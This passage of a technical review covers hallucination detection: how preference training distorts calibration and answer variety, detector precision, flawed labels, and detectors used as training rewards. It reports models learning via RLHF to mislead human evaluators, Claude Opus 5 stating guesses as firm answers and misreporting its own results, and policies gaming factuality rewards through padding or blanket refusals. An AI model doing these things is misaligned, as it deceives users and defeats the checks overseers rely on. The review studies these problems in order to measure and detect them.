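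Their explanation resembles the argument about δ. Suppose a model gives its most likely answers a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Making those answers a little less likely would improve its predictions, so pretraining should already have done it. This correction requires the model to estimate roughly how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. Preference training does not reward accurate predictions, so it has no such built-in correction.

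Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained to imitate good answers were both better calibrated than a version trained further with DPO. This is fairly direct evidence that preference training harms calibration, though it comes from a single small model. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, even in base models. When a base model reasoned first on school mathematics problems, its most common answer was almost always right, but many of its samples gave different answers. A current reasoning model's miscalibration may therefore have several causes.

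Overconfidence alone does not make a detector useless. If the scores still rank the answers in the same order, the developer only needs a new threshold. The problem is more serious when right and wrong answers get the same score, as happens with semantic entropy when all the samples agree.

### Answers that grow alike

The RLHF objective itself can push samples towards agreement. For two answers *a* and *b*, the policy that maximizes the objective satisfies

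π(a) / π(b) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ] · [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/β)

where *p* is the share of raters who prefer *a*, and the reward model has learned that share exactly. Suppose the starting model is evenly split between 1890 and 1892 as the opening date of the Forth Bridge, and 60% of raters happen to prefer the answer with 1892. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. The trained model now gives the wrong date 98% of the time, and ten samples all agree in about 84% of trials. Before training, they would almost never have agreed.

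*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this effect for both RLHF and DPO, and describes it as vastly over-representing the majority's preference. Real training stops before reaching the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, examined the consequences for semantic entropy and related measures. For each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, Liu sampled ten answers from a post-trained model and grouped them. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy cannot rank those answers, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. Token entropy did slightly better, at 0.60. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 only reduced the share of single-group questions to 38%.

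To find the cause, Liu compared models at different stages of training:

| Model | Stage | Questions with all ten answers alike |
|---|---|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | Base model | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | After post-training | 28.5% |
| Zephyr (from Mistral-7B) | Base model | 0.0% |
| Zephyr | After imitation training | 1.5% |
| Zephyr | After DPO | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3 (from Llama-3.1-8B) | After DPO and checkable rewards | 0.5% |

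Liu attributes the effect to DPO, but DPO had a visible effect in only one chain, where it added just 2.5 percentage points. The comparison for Qwen3 covers its whole post-training, so the much larger rise there can't be traced to a particular step. The main measure groups answers by the word pairs they share, so a base model that keeps rephrasing one answer looks more varied than it is. Under a measure closer to meaning, the post-trained model's answers formed a single group for 79% of questions, almost double the headline figure.

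TruthfulQA is also an unusually hard test, because it asks about misconceptions that models tend to repeat. Even token entropy scored only 0.52 on the whole set, although it reached 0.72 on school mathematics. The experiment shows that answers can become too uniform for sampling to work, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens on ordinary questions.

Other studies also find that reinforcement learning makes a model's output less varied. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's responses fell continuously during an RLHF run. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that first-token probabilities became steadily more concentrated and that outputs grew more alike in meaning as well as style. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*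 (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that reinforcement learning on preferences consistently gives less varied output than supervised training.

The same loss of variety occurs when the reward comes from a program that checks answers rather than from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 answers to each mathematics question from two small Qwen models, before and after such training. The final answers became less varied at every level of difficulty, and on questions that the base model almost never got right, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that variety fell, even more so on questions a model had not solved. The cause is therefore probably training for reward in general, rather than anything specific to human preferences.

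However, some loss of variety is an improvement, because a model that stops making random errors also varies less. *BODHI* (2026), which tested models on mazes and other tasks, notes that part of the fall in entropy could come from models giving less probability to invalid continuations.

### What feedback does to the answers

InstructGPT is the usual evidence that feedback training helps. It hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks with supplied text, and gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often. But GPT-3 had received neither imitation training nor RLHF, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of preferences. In the same study, Ouyang and colleagues found that the model trained only to imitate good answers hallucinated less than the models that were then trained with RLHF.

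*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) separated the two steps for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows the results on biographies, with the average number of facts per answer.

| Version | Factual precision | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model, shown five examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After imitating human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After standard DPO as well | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
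| After FLAME's version of both steps | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Standard DPO lowered the biographies' factual precision, but imitation training had already caused most of the decline. DPO also made the biographies about a fifth longer, adding 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 wrong ones to each. It raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6% on a broader set of factual questions and lowered it slightly on a third set. The experiment used preferences from the model rather than from people, so it tests a common form of preference training but not human judgment.

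A pilot experiment with a smaller Llama 2 points to one reason for the errors. Lin and colleagues had the model write some biographies from memory and others while consulting documents. The biographies written with documents were more accurate, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer them. Its factual precision without documents then fell to 23.5%, compared with 41.6% when both the preferred and the rejected biographies came from memory. The model had probably learned to write as if it knew details that it didn't. FLAME avoids this by using the model's own answers as training examples for factual questions.

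RLHF can also make a model's errors harder for people to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages or the computer programs it wrote. RLHF made the models more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. People would presumably have caught more errors with more time, but contractors who label training data also work under time pressure. Labels gathered after RLHF may therefore miss more errors than labels gathered before it.

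Reinforcement learning can also make models less likely to refuse to answer, which is the plainest warning sign. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that lacked the information needed for a solution. Standard training with rewards for correct answers cut the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80%. This drop is expected under the incentive argument, because every problem in ordinary training has an answer and declining never earns a reward. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data reversed much of the drop, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

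### Repairing the confidence

The simplest repair is to rescale the model's probabilities without changing the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that an RLHF model from Anthropic looked badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on their tests. This method divides the logarithms of the probabilities by the temperature, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a confidence of 95% into 76%. Such answers keep the same order of confidence, so the training had mostly distorted the scale rather than destroyed the information. The repair has limits, however, because in Liu's result a higher temperature hardly changed how often ten full answers agreed.

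Asking the model to state its confidence as a number can also work. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence RLHF models stated was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the error. Their questions had short answers. For sentences from long answers, Obeso and colleagues found that asking the model was little better than guessing.

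Developers can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues presented in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), has the model give both an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that a model does best on average by reporting its true confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

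p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. If the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.09 when the model states 30% and −0.27 when it states 90%. When *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is p², so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases the reward. Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on tasks unlike those in training, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

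RLCR does not discourage guessing, because the expected reward for a guess, p², is never negative. It attaches a confidence estimate to the guess, and the user can decide how much confidence to require. TruthRL, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), instead encourages the model to abstain when it is unsure. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a hallucination −1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in the penalty formula. By the same calculation, KnowRL's rewards favour answering only when confidence is above two thirds.

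The change matters in GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question. Suppose one of four answers is right, two are wrong and one is an abstention. With ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, the abstention and both wrong answers each get an advantage of −0.58. With TruthRL's rewards, the abstention gets +0.30 and the wrong answers get −0.90, so training makes the abstention more likely. Across four sets of factual questions, TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

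Both methods need to know which answers are right, so for long answers they depend on a detector.

### Confident guesses by Claude Opus 5

Leading models still present some of their guesses as firm answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

Anthropic found these cases by reviewing about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of the model's reinforcement learning. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarized the episodes in stages and picked out recurring behaviour. Various Claude models then read about 400 episodes in full, and a person checked the notable claims. The evidence of uncertainty came from the model's thinking text, the reasoning it writes before its answer. In one episode, the model was given a cube-folding puzzle but could not make out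 the diagram. In its thinking text, it chose option B because that was the typical answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that B was the only option consistent with the folded shape.

Most of the cases involved mathematics. More rarely, the final answer differed from the one in the thinking text, as when the model repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 and then reported 0.82. Anthropic gives no rate for either pattern. The review could not detect guesses that left no trace in the thinking text, and it does not show which part of training caused the behaviour.

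A separate test of overconfidence, which measured whether the model read the documentation before running an unfamiliar command, did not detect the problem. Opus 5 earned almost full marks, more than any earlier Claude model. People who tried the model before its release did notice unsupported claims, often followed by dramatic retractions. On closed-book questions, Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated slightly more.

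### Which signals survive

Differences between repeated answers still help detect hallucinations in recent models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also tested this on SimpleQA by having each model answer twice and judge whether its two answers were consistent. The system abstained if they were not. The figures below are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and its score of right answers minus wrong ones.

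| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, and roughly four in five of the answers it withheld were wrong. Post-training had therefore not made these models' guesses uniform. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, which allow many different guesses, unlike the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Farquhar and colleagues had also tested semantic entropy on chat models, including Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF. Sampling can still catch arbitrary guesses, but low entropy is weaker evidence of truth after training that makes answers more alike.

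After preference training, token probabilities keep much of their order but their scale changes, so a developer has to recalibrate them after each round. In Liu's Zephyr models, average token entropy fell from 1.18 nats in the base model to 0.78 after DPO. An entropy threshold chosen on the base model would therefore flag far fewer tokens in the trained model, whether or not the trained model made fewer mistakes.

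A model's refusals and how confident it sounds are the least dependable signals, because training acts on them directly. A model declines or hedges about as often as its training rewards favor doing so. Its stated confidence is more useful if training rewarded the model for stating it accurately, as RLCR does.

Internal activations seem to remain more reliable as warning signs. Obeso and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, which had already been through post-training. Anthropic also used a tool that translates Opus 5's activations into short descriptions. When the model invented facts, the descriptions often identified the content as a fabrication, even though the answer gave no sign of it. These readings came from an earlier version of the model and mostly from conversations that monitoring had already flagged, so they do not show how many inventions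 the tool would miss. However, Wen and colleagues found that probes that could detect deliberately planted deception did not detect the misleading answers that RLHF had produced. Probes may therefore need new labels after each round of training.

Preference training affects outside evidence less than any other signal, because that evidence does not come from the model. Persuasive prose can still mislead a person who compares an answer with a web page, but a checker given only an extracted claim, such as "The Forth Bridge opened in 1892", is not exposed to that prose.

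## How often are the detectors right?

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It flags 40 of the false claims and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, so the precision is about 30%.

By the usual measure, this is a good detector. If its scores for false and correct claims follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93. But AUROC does not depend on how common false claims are, while precision does, and here there are 19 correct claims for every false one. If *h* is the share of claims that are false, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate,

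precision = r·h / ( r·h + f·(1 − h) )

Most flags are right only if the false alarm rate *f* is below r·h/(1 − h), where *r* is the share of hallucinations the detector catches and *h* is the hallucination rate. That limit is 4.2% here. As a model improves, *h* falls, and *f* must be even lower for most flags to be right.

Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but makes the detector miss more false claims. The table shows this tradeoff for the same detector and the same 1,000 claims, again assuming bell curves.

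| Threshold | False alarm rate | Recall | Flags | Right flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 2% | 53% | 45 | 26 | 58% |
| Middle | 10% | 80% | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| Low | 30% | 95% | 332 | 47 | 14% |

A low threshold makes sense if each flag only triggers a quick second check. If each flag interrupts a reader, the high threshold is better, even though it misses almost half of the errors.

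*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a real detector with almost the same error rates as this example. It flagged 916 of 2,700 answers in RAGTruth, and 740 of those contained hallucinations according to human labels. Recall was 78.5%, and these figures imply a false alarm rate of about 10%. But precision was 81%, because about 35% of the answers contained a hallucination. If only 5% had contained one, the same error rates would have given a precision of 29%. The results come from the best of five training runs, so they somewhat overstate the detector's typical performance.

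*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports results for a detector called Jev on a set of conversations based on RAGTruth that contained just 12 hallucinations. Jev had an AUROC of 0.976 but an F1 score of only 0.522 at a threshold of 0.5. That F1 score could mean either that Jev flagged 34 replies and was right about 12, or that it flagged 11 and was right about six. Some of the false alarms were replies that mentioned a planted falsehood only to retract it.

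### Labels based on shared words

A detector's score also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many studies of closed-book questions have used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference answer share in the same order, then takes the harmonic mean of the fractions of each text that the sequence covers. Researchers commonly label an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3.

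Suppose the question is what the Forth Bridge is made of, and the reference answer is "steel". The correct answer "The Forth Bridge is made of steel" shares only one of its seven words with the reference, so it scores 0.25 and the rule labels it a hallucination. If the question is when the bridge opened, and the reference answer is "4 March 1890", the wrong answer "4 March 1892" shares two of its three words with the reference, so it scores 0.67 and passes.

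In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak and colleagues measured how much such labels distort detector scores. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered three sets of questions from memory. The team evaluated six detectors against both ROUGE-L labels and labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer was correct in meaning. The table shows the average AUROC for three of the detectors. EigenScore measures how much a model's hidden states differ between repeated answers.

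| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

The largest drop was for perplexity on one set of Mistral's answers, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall, which divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the fall is 31%. Perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better on Llama's answers with the new labels, so not every score had been inflated.

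Three people judged each of 200 answers from Mistral to find out which labels were closer to the truth. They agreed with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucination labels but only 40% of ROUGE-L's. The team chose many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers. GPT-4o-mini is still an imperfect substitute for human labels. It also counted refusals as hallucinations, which gives a detector credit for flagging "I don't know".

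Answer length explains much of the inflation. A long answer usually shares a small proportion of its words with a short reference, so ROUGE-L tends to label it as incorrect. EigenScore tends to flag the same answers because its scores rise with length, with correlations of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, AUROC with ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on one question set, although the repetition added no information.

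Length is also a real sign of error, since wrong answers tended to be longer under GPT-4o-mini's labels too. With five example answers in each prompt, the best of three simple measures based on length had an average AUROC of 0.75 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of ten answers, did only slightly better, with 0.77 and 0.73.

### Planted errors and missed errors

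Some benchmarks use errors that a model wrote on request. HaluEval, one of the most popular, pairs correct answers with wrong ones that ChatGPT was told to invent. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions. But in *PARALLAX* (2026), Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached 0.98 by comparing only the words in the correct and wrong answers, without any model's activations. A near-perfect score on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything about the model's knowledge.

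Errors that models make without being asked to are much harder to detect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a text classifier that had an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on natural errors. They took the natural errors from benchmarks of grounded answers, including their own, TRIVIA+, in which people labelled each sentence.

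About 35% of the samples in TRIVIA+ contain a hallucination, a higher rate than ordinary use would produce, because the team chose questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the reference. They did this to make the best use of the annotators' time, but it means that a detector's precision will be higher on TRIVIA+ than on a model that rarely hallucinates.

Human annotators can also miss errors. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), a second round of annotation on 408 RAGTruth examples raised the number of passages marked as hallucinations from 86 to 865. The new annotators may have applied a stricter standard, but a tenfold increase suggests that many apparent false alarms on RAGTruth are real hallucinations. *Just Ask Jev* describes an answer that was labeled as having no hallucination even though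 it added "which killed 224 people", a figure absent from the source.

### Comparisons on grounded answers

Human labels and a model's own uncertainty are rarely available for the same answers. People label saved text, but a detector that uses uncertainty or activations needs access to the model that wrote the text, which may be closed or out of use. Researchers can generate new answers, but they usually have a language model label them to save money. As a result, each of the main comparisons either leaves out at least one kind of detector or uses labels from a model.

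*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest comparisons with human labels. The team tested text-based judges and probes on the three kinds of answers in RAGTruth. The probes read Qwen3-4B's activations as it processed answers written by other models. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B answered questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set, so the team could also measure the model's own uncertainty. The table shows AUROC.

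| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth business descriptions | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, trained as a judge | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no extra training | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.846 |
| Best of three probes | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.784 |
| DeBERTa, a smaller trained classifier | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 | 0.636 |
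| Combined uncertainty scores | – | – | – | 0.690 |

Training on labelled mistakes improved detection the most, raising Qwen3-4B's AUROC on summaries from 0.642 to 0.918, well above GPT-5.4-mini's. Probes were about as accurate as GPT-5.4-mini on RAGTruth. Uncertainty was a much weaker detector than the trained judge on SQuAD 2.0, which makes sense for grounded answers because a model can be sure of a statement that the supplied document doesn't support.

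A detector can have a high F1 score even if it can't tell hallucinations from correct answers. On business descriptions, DeBERTa's AUROC of 0.49 is no better than guessing, but its F1 score was 78.3%. A detector that flags every answer has an F1 score of 2h/(1 + h), where *h* is the share of answers with a hallucination. This gives 78.3% when *h* is 64%, so DeBERTa may have been flagging almost everything. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found two metrics that flagged almost everything on conversations where most replies were hallucinated, which made them appear to agree with better detectors.

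A trained detector's advantage may also disappear on new data. Kulkarni and colleagues tested Critic, a classifier trained on conversations based on supplied documents. On three similar sets of conversations, its weighted F1 scores were 0.74 to 0.83. On HaluEval, its score fell to 0.49 for conversations and 0.53 for questions, about the level of guessing. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, scored 0.66 to 0.84 on the same five sets. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends training every detector on one dataset and testing it on another, a test that Parchiev and colleagues' trained judge has not yet passed.

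The evidence on probes is less consistent. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods on 500 RAGTruth answers, and every AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.57. The small dataset, with only 400 answers for training and 100 for testing, probably explains part of the conflict with Parchiev and colleagues. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe took more than 49,000 numbers per answer as input, far too many to learn from 400 examples without a strong signal. The same probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on HaluBench, which contains answers to questions from several fields, though an automatic judge supplied those labels.

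For *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four Llama and Qwen models write new answers to RAGTruth's prompts and used GPT-4o-mini to label them. A standard probe scored between 0.70 and 0.78, perplexity between 0.62 and 0.74, and stated confidence between 0.60 and 0.68. Semantic entropy scored only 0.51 to 0.61, probably because long answers differ in content whether or not they contain errors.

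### Comparisons on closed-book answers

Semantic entropy does much better on short closed-book questions. The table combines AUROC results from *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) with averages from Janiak and colleagues. The 2026 paper tested Llama-3.2-3B on trivia and two sets of medical or biomedical questions. Janiak and colleagues took their labels from GPT-4o-mini and had people check only a small sample.

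| Signal | Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B, BioASQ | Llama-3.2-3B, MedicalQA | Llama-3.1-8B, three sets | Mistral-7B, three sets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability of the answer | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Better of two probes | 0.813 | 0.697 | 0.642 | – | – |
| Length of one answer | – | – | – | 0.671 | 0.693 |

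Semantic entropy was the best signal in three of the five columns and close to the best in the other two. On MedicalQA, no signal scored above 0.70. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 22% of those questions correctly, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a precision of 78%.

The ranking changes in Li and colleagues' tests on eight question sets, about half of which supply a passage. The standard probe averaged 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the model, and semantic entropy only 0.59 to 0.66. The tests favoured the probe because Li and colleagues trained it on questions from the same sets used for testing, and gave semantic entropy five sampled answers, where Farquhar and colleagues had used ten. A probe is therefore the better choice for a developer who has labelled examples of the questions users will ask, and semantic entropy is the safer choice for one who doesn't.

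None of these studies includes a claim checker that searches for evidence. Researchers usually test such checkers on long answers, as with the FaStFact-Bench results for VeriScore and EAVer, and test semantic entropy on short ones. The available results therefore don't show whether searching for evidence is more accurate than measuring uncertainty on the same closed-book answers.

### An audit of 300 claims

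Amatya and colleagues checked how often VeriScore's verdicts on individual claims were right. They took 50 claims each from Llama-3.1-8B and five versions of it that they had trained with different factuality methods, with at most one claim per answer. Two thirds of the claims came from biographies and the rest from answers to more general factual questions. They balanced the sample so that VeriScore had accepted about half of the claims.

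Two of the paper's authors labelled the claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. For each claim they saw the prompt, the original sentence, the sentences around it and up to ten search results. They had to judge from this evidence alone and could mark it as inconclusive, which the team counted as unsupported. Both annotators decided that 24 of the 300 supposed claims were not claims.

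The two annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims that both labelled. VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%. It agreed with their consensus on 84%, but the consensus leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, and those are probably the hardest. The 84% figure therefore does not show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person.

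VeriScore was more reliable when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one. Where the two annotators agreed, it matched their verdict on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. These two figures are more informative than the overall 84%, which depends on the mix of accepted and rejected claims in the sample. VeriScore accepted about 43% of the claims in the original model's biographies. If the audit's error rates apply there, about 79% of its verdicts were right and about 62% of the claims were supported, so its factual precision scores may be much too low.

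The filter that removes irrelevant claims had a similar weakness. Both annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Scores calculated after filtering therefore penalize many relevant claims.

Even the list of claims is unstable. When the team ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, fewer than half produced identical lists. For the answer about the Forth Bridge, counting the two engineers as one claim gives a factual precision of 4/5 (0.80), and counting them as separate claims gives 5/6 (0.83). Such differences partly cancel out over hundreds of answers, but they can easily reverse the ranking of two similar answers.

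The choice of evidence had a much larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims from the same answers against Wikipedia instead of web search, factual precision on biographies fell by about twenty points, and the original model's score fell from 35% to 14%. The verdicts matched on 73% of the original model's claims. Two trained models that scored below the original model with web search scored above it with Wikipedia.

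The audit used only two annotators, who also co-wrote the study, and covered only answers from versions of one small model. If VeriScore checked a stronger model that made fewer unsupported claims, an even larger share of its rejections would probably be wrong.

### Ranking, estimating and flagging

A detector can rank answers well even if its scores are wrong, as long as the errors affect all answers about equally. Developers should therefore compare answers using the same extractor, evidence and judge, and trust only large differences. Amatya and colleagues found that replacing the model that graded their short answers changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, but the two trained models with by far the lowest accuracy stayed at the bottom. The switch to Wikipedia reordered models whose scores had been close. When ranking pairs of answers for preference training, a developer can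 score each answer several times and discard pairs whose scores are close.

Estimating a hallucination rate is harder, because the share of claims that a detector flags is not the share that are false. If the recall *r* and false alarm rate *f* are known,

true rate = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

In the opening example, the detector flags 13.5% of claims, and the formula gives a true hallucination rate of (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate were 12% instead of 10%, the same flags would imply a true rate of only 2.2%. The flagged share also understates improvement. If the true rate fell by half, to 2.5%, the detector would still flag 11.75% of claims. A developer who needs an actual rate should have people label random samples of both flagged and unflagged claims from the model in question.

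Flagging a single claim to a reader is the most demanding use, because errors can't average out over many claims. At the accuracy VeriScore had in the audit, about one in three warnings would flag a supported claim, and some of the rest would flag true claims for which the search found no evidence. A warning should therefore be worded as "could not confirm this claim" and link to the pages the search found.

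VeriScore's acceptances are much more reliable, but a long answer can still contain errors even if VeriScore accepts every claim. If each acceptance has a 3% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 accepted claims has a 46% chance of containing at least one that the evidence does not support.

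## Can a detector serve as the reward without being gamed?

Reward gaming happens when a policy raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted the reward to measure. In the best-documented cases, the policy learns to give answers that the checker correctly accepts but that are of little use to a reader, such as refusals, copied sentences and true but irrelevant statements.

### From verdicts to a reward

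Suppose a policy in training writes four answers to the request "Tell me about the Forth Bridge". A claim checker such as VeriScore gives verdicts on the claims in each answer, a formula turns the verdicts into one number per answer, and GRPO uses the four numbers to update the policy. RLFH, an early method of this kind from 2024, converted the verdict on each statement into rewards for individual tokens. Many later methods give the whole answer a single reward.

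Several later studies test the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the work that needed 32 GPUs for its checker alone. As Amatya and colleagues describe it, the reward is

r = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μw

where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number. The term *w* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The 1 in the denominator prevents a division by zero when an answer has no claims. It also favours longer answers, because at 80% precision the first term is 0.67 for five claims and 0.76 for 20.

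The binary retrieval-augmented reward, also from 2025, uses a verifier that, as Luo and colleagues describe it, compares the whole answer with retrieved documents. The verifier gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so the reward involves no counting.

The table shows the scores of four answers under both rewards. The scores leave out the terms for detail and relevance, and assume that the search finds a page contradicting "wrought iron".

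| Answer | Supported claims | S/(1 + T) | Advantage | Binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five claims, with "steel" | 5 of 5 | 0.83 | +0.95 | 1 | +1 |
| Five claims, with "wrought iron" | 4 of 5 | 0.67 | −0.28 | 0 | −1 |
| The same, plus five pointless truths | 9 of 10 | 0.82 | +0.84 | 0 | −1 |
| One true sentence | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | −1.52 | 1 | +1 |

Under the claim-count reward, padding the wrong answer with remarks such as "The Forth Bridge is a bridge" earns almost as much reward as correcting it. The padding adds 0.15, more than the relevance term can subtract, because that term's weight in the released settings is 0.1.

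Padding an answer that contains an error does not raise its binary reward, because the error is still there. But the binary reward passes a false claim if no retrieved page contradicts it. It also gives one true sentence the same score as a full and correct answer, and by its definition an empty answer gets full marks. The verifier's errors also favor short answers. If it wrongly reports a contradiction for 2% of correct claims, a correct answer with five claims fails about 10% of the time and one with 20 claims about 33%. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages the policy from writing less and less.

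Luo and colleagues trained five models with each reward, as baselines for their own method. The table shows VeriScore's F1@K, averaged over five sets of questions.

| Model | Before training | Claim-count reward | Binary reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

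Both rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 6.5 points, but neither helped the two smaller Qwen models. The claim-count reward is based on VeriScore's own verdicts, so some of its gains could come from gaming. But researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method carefully, so the rewards may work better than they did in these results.

### Five methods tested again

Amatya and colleagues re-ran five factuality methods, first in their original setups and then all on the same model with the same tests. None of the results reproduced in full. FLAME again gave more accurate biographies than standard training, but by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6. Its developers had reported no loss of helpfulness, but in the new test a grader preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's in only 37.7% of comparisons, against 51.2% in the original.

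KnowRL rewards a refusal more than a wrong answer, so a policy can learn to refuse almost everything. In four training runs that either used the released settings or skipped a preparatory imitation stage, the policy ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. In a run with the paper's settings and the imitation stage, refusals stayed near 0.2%.

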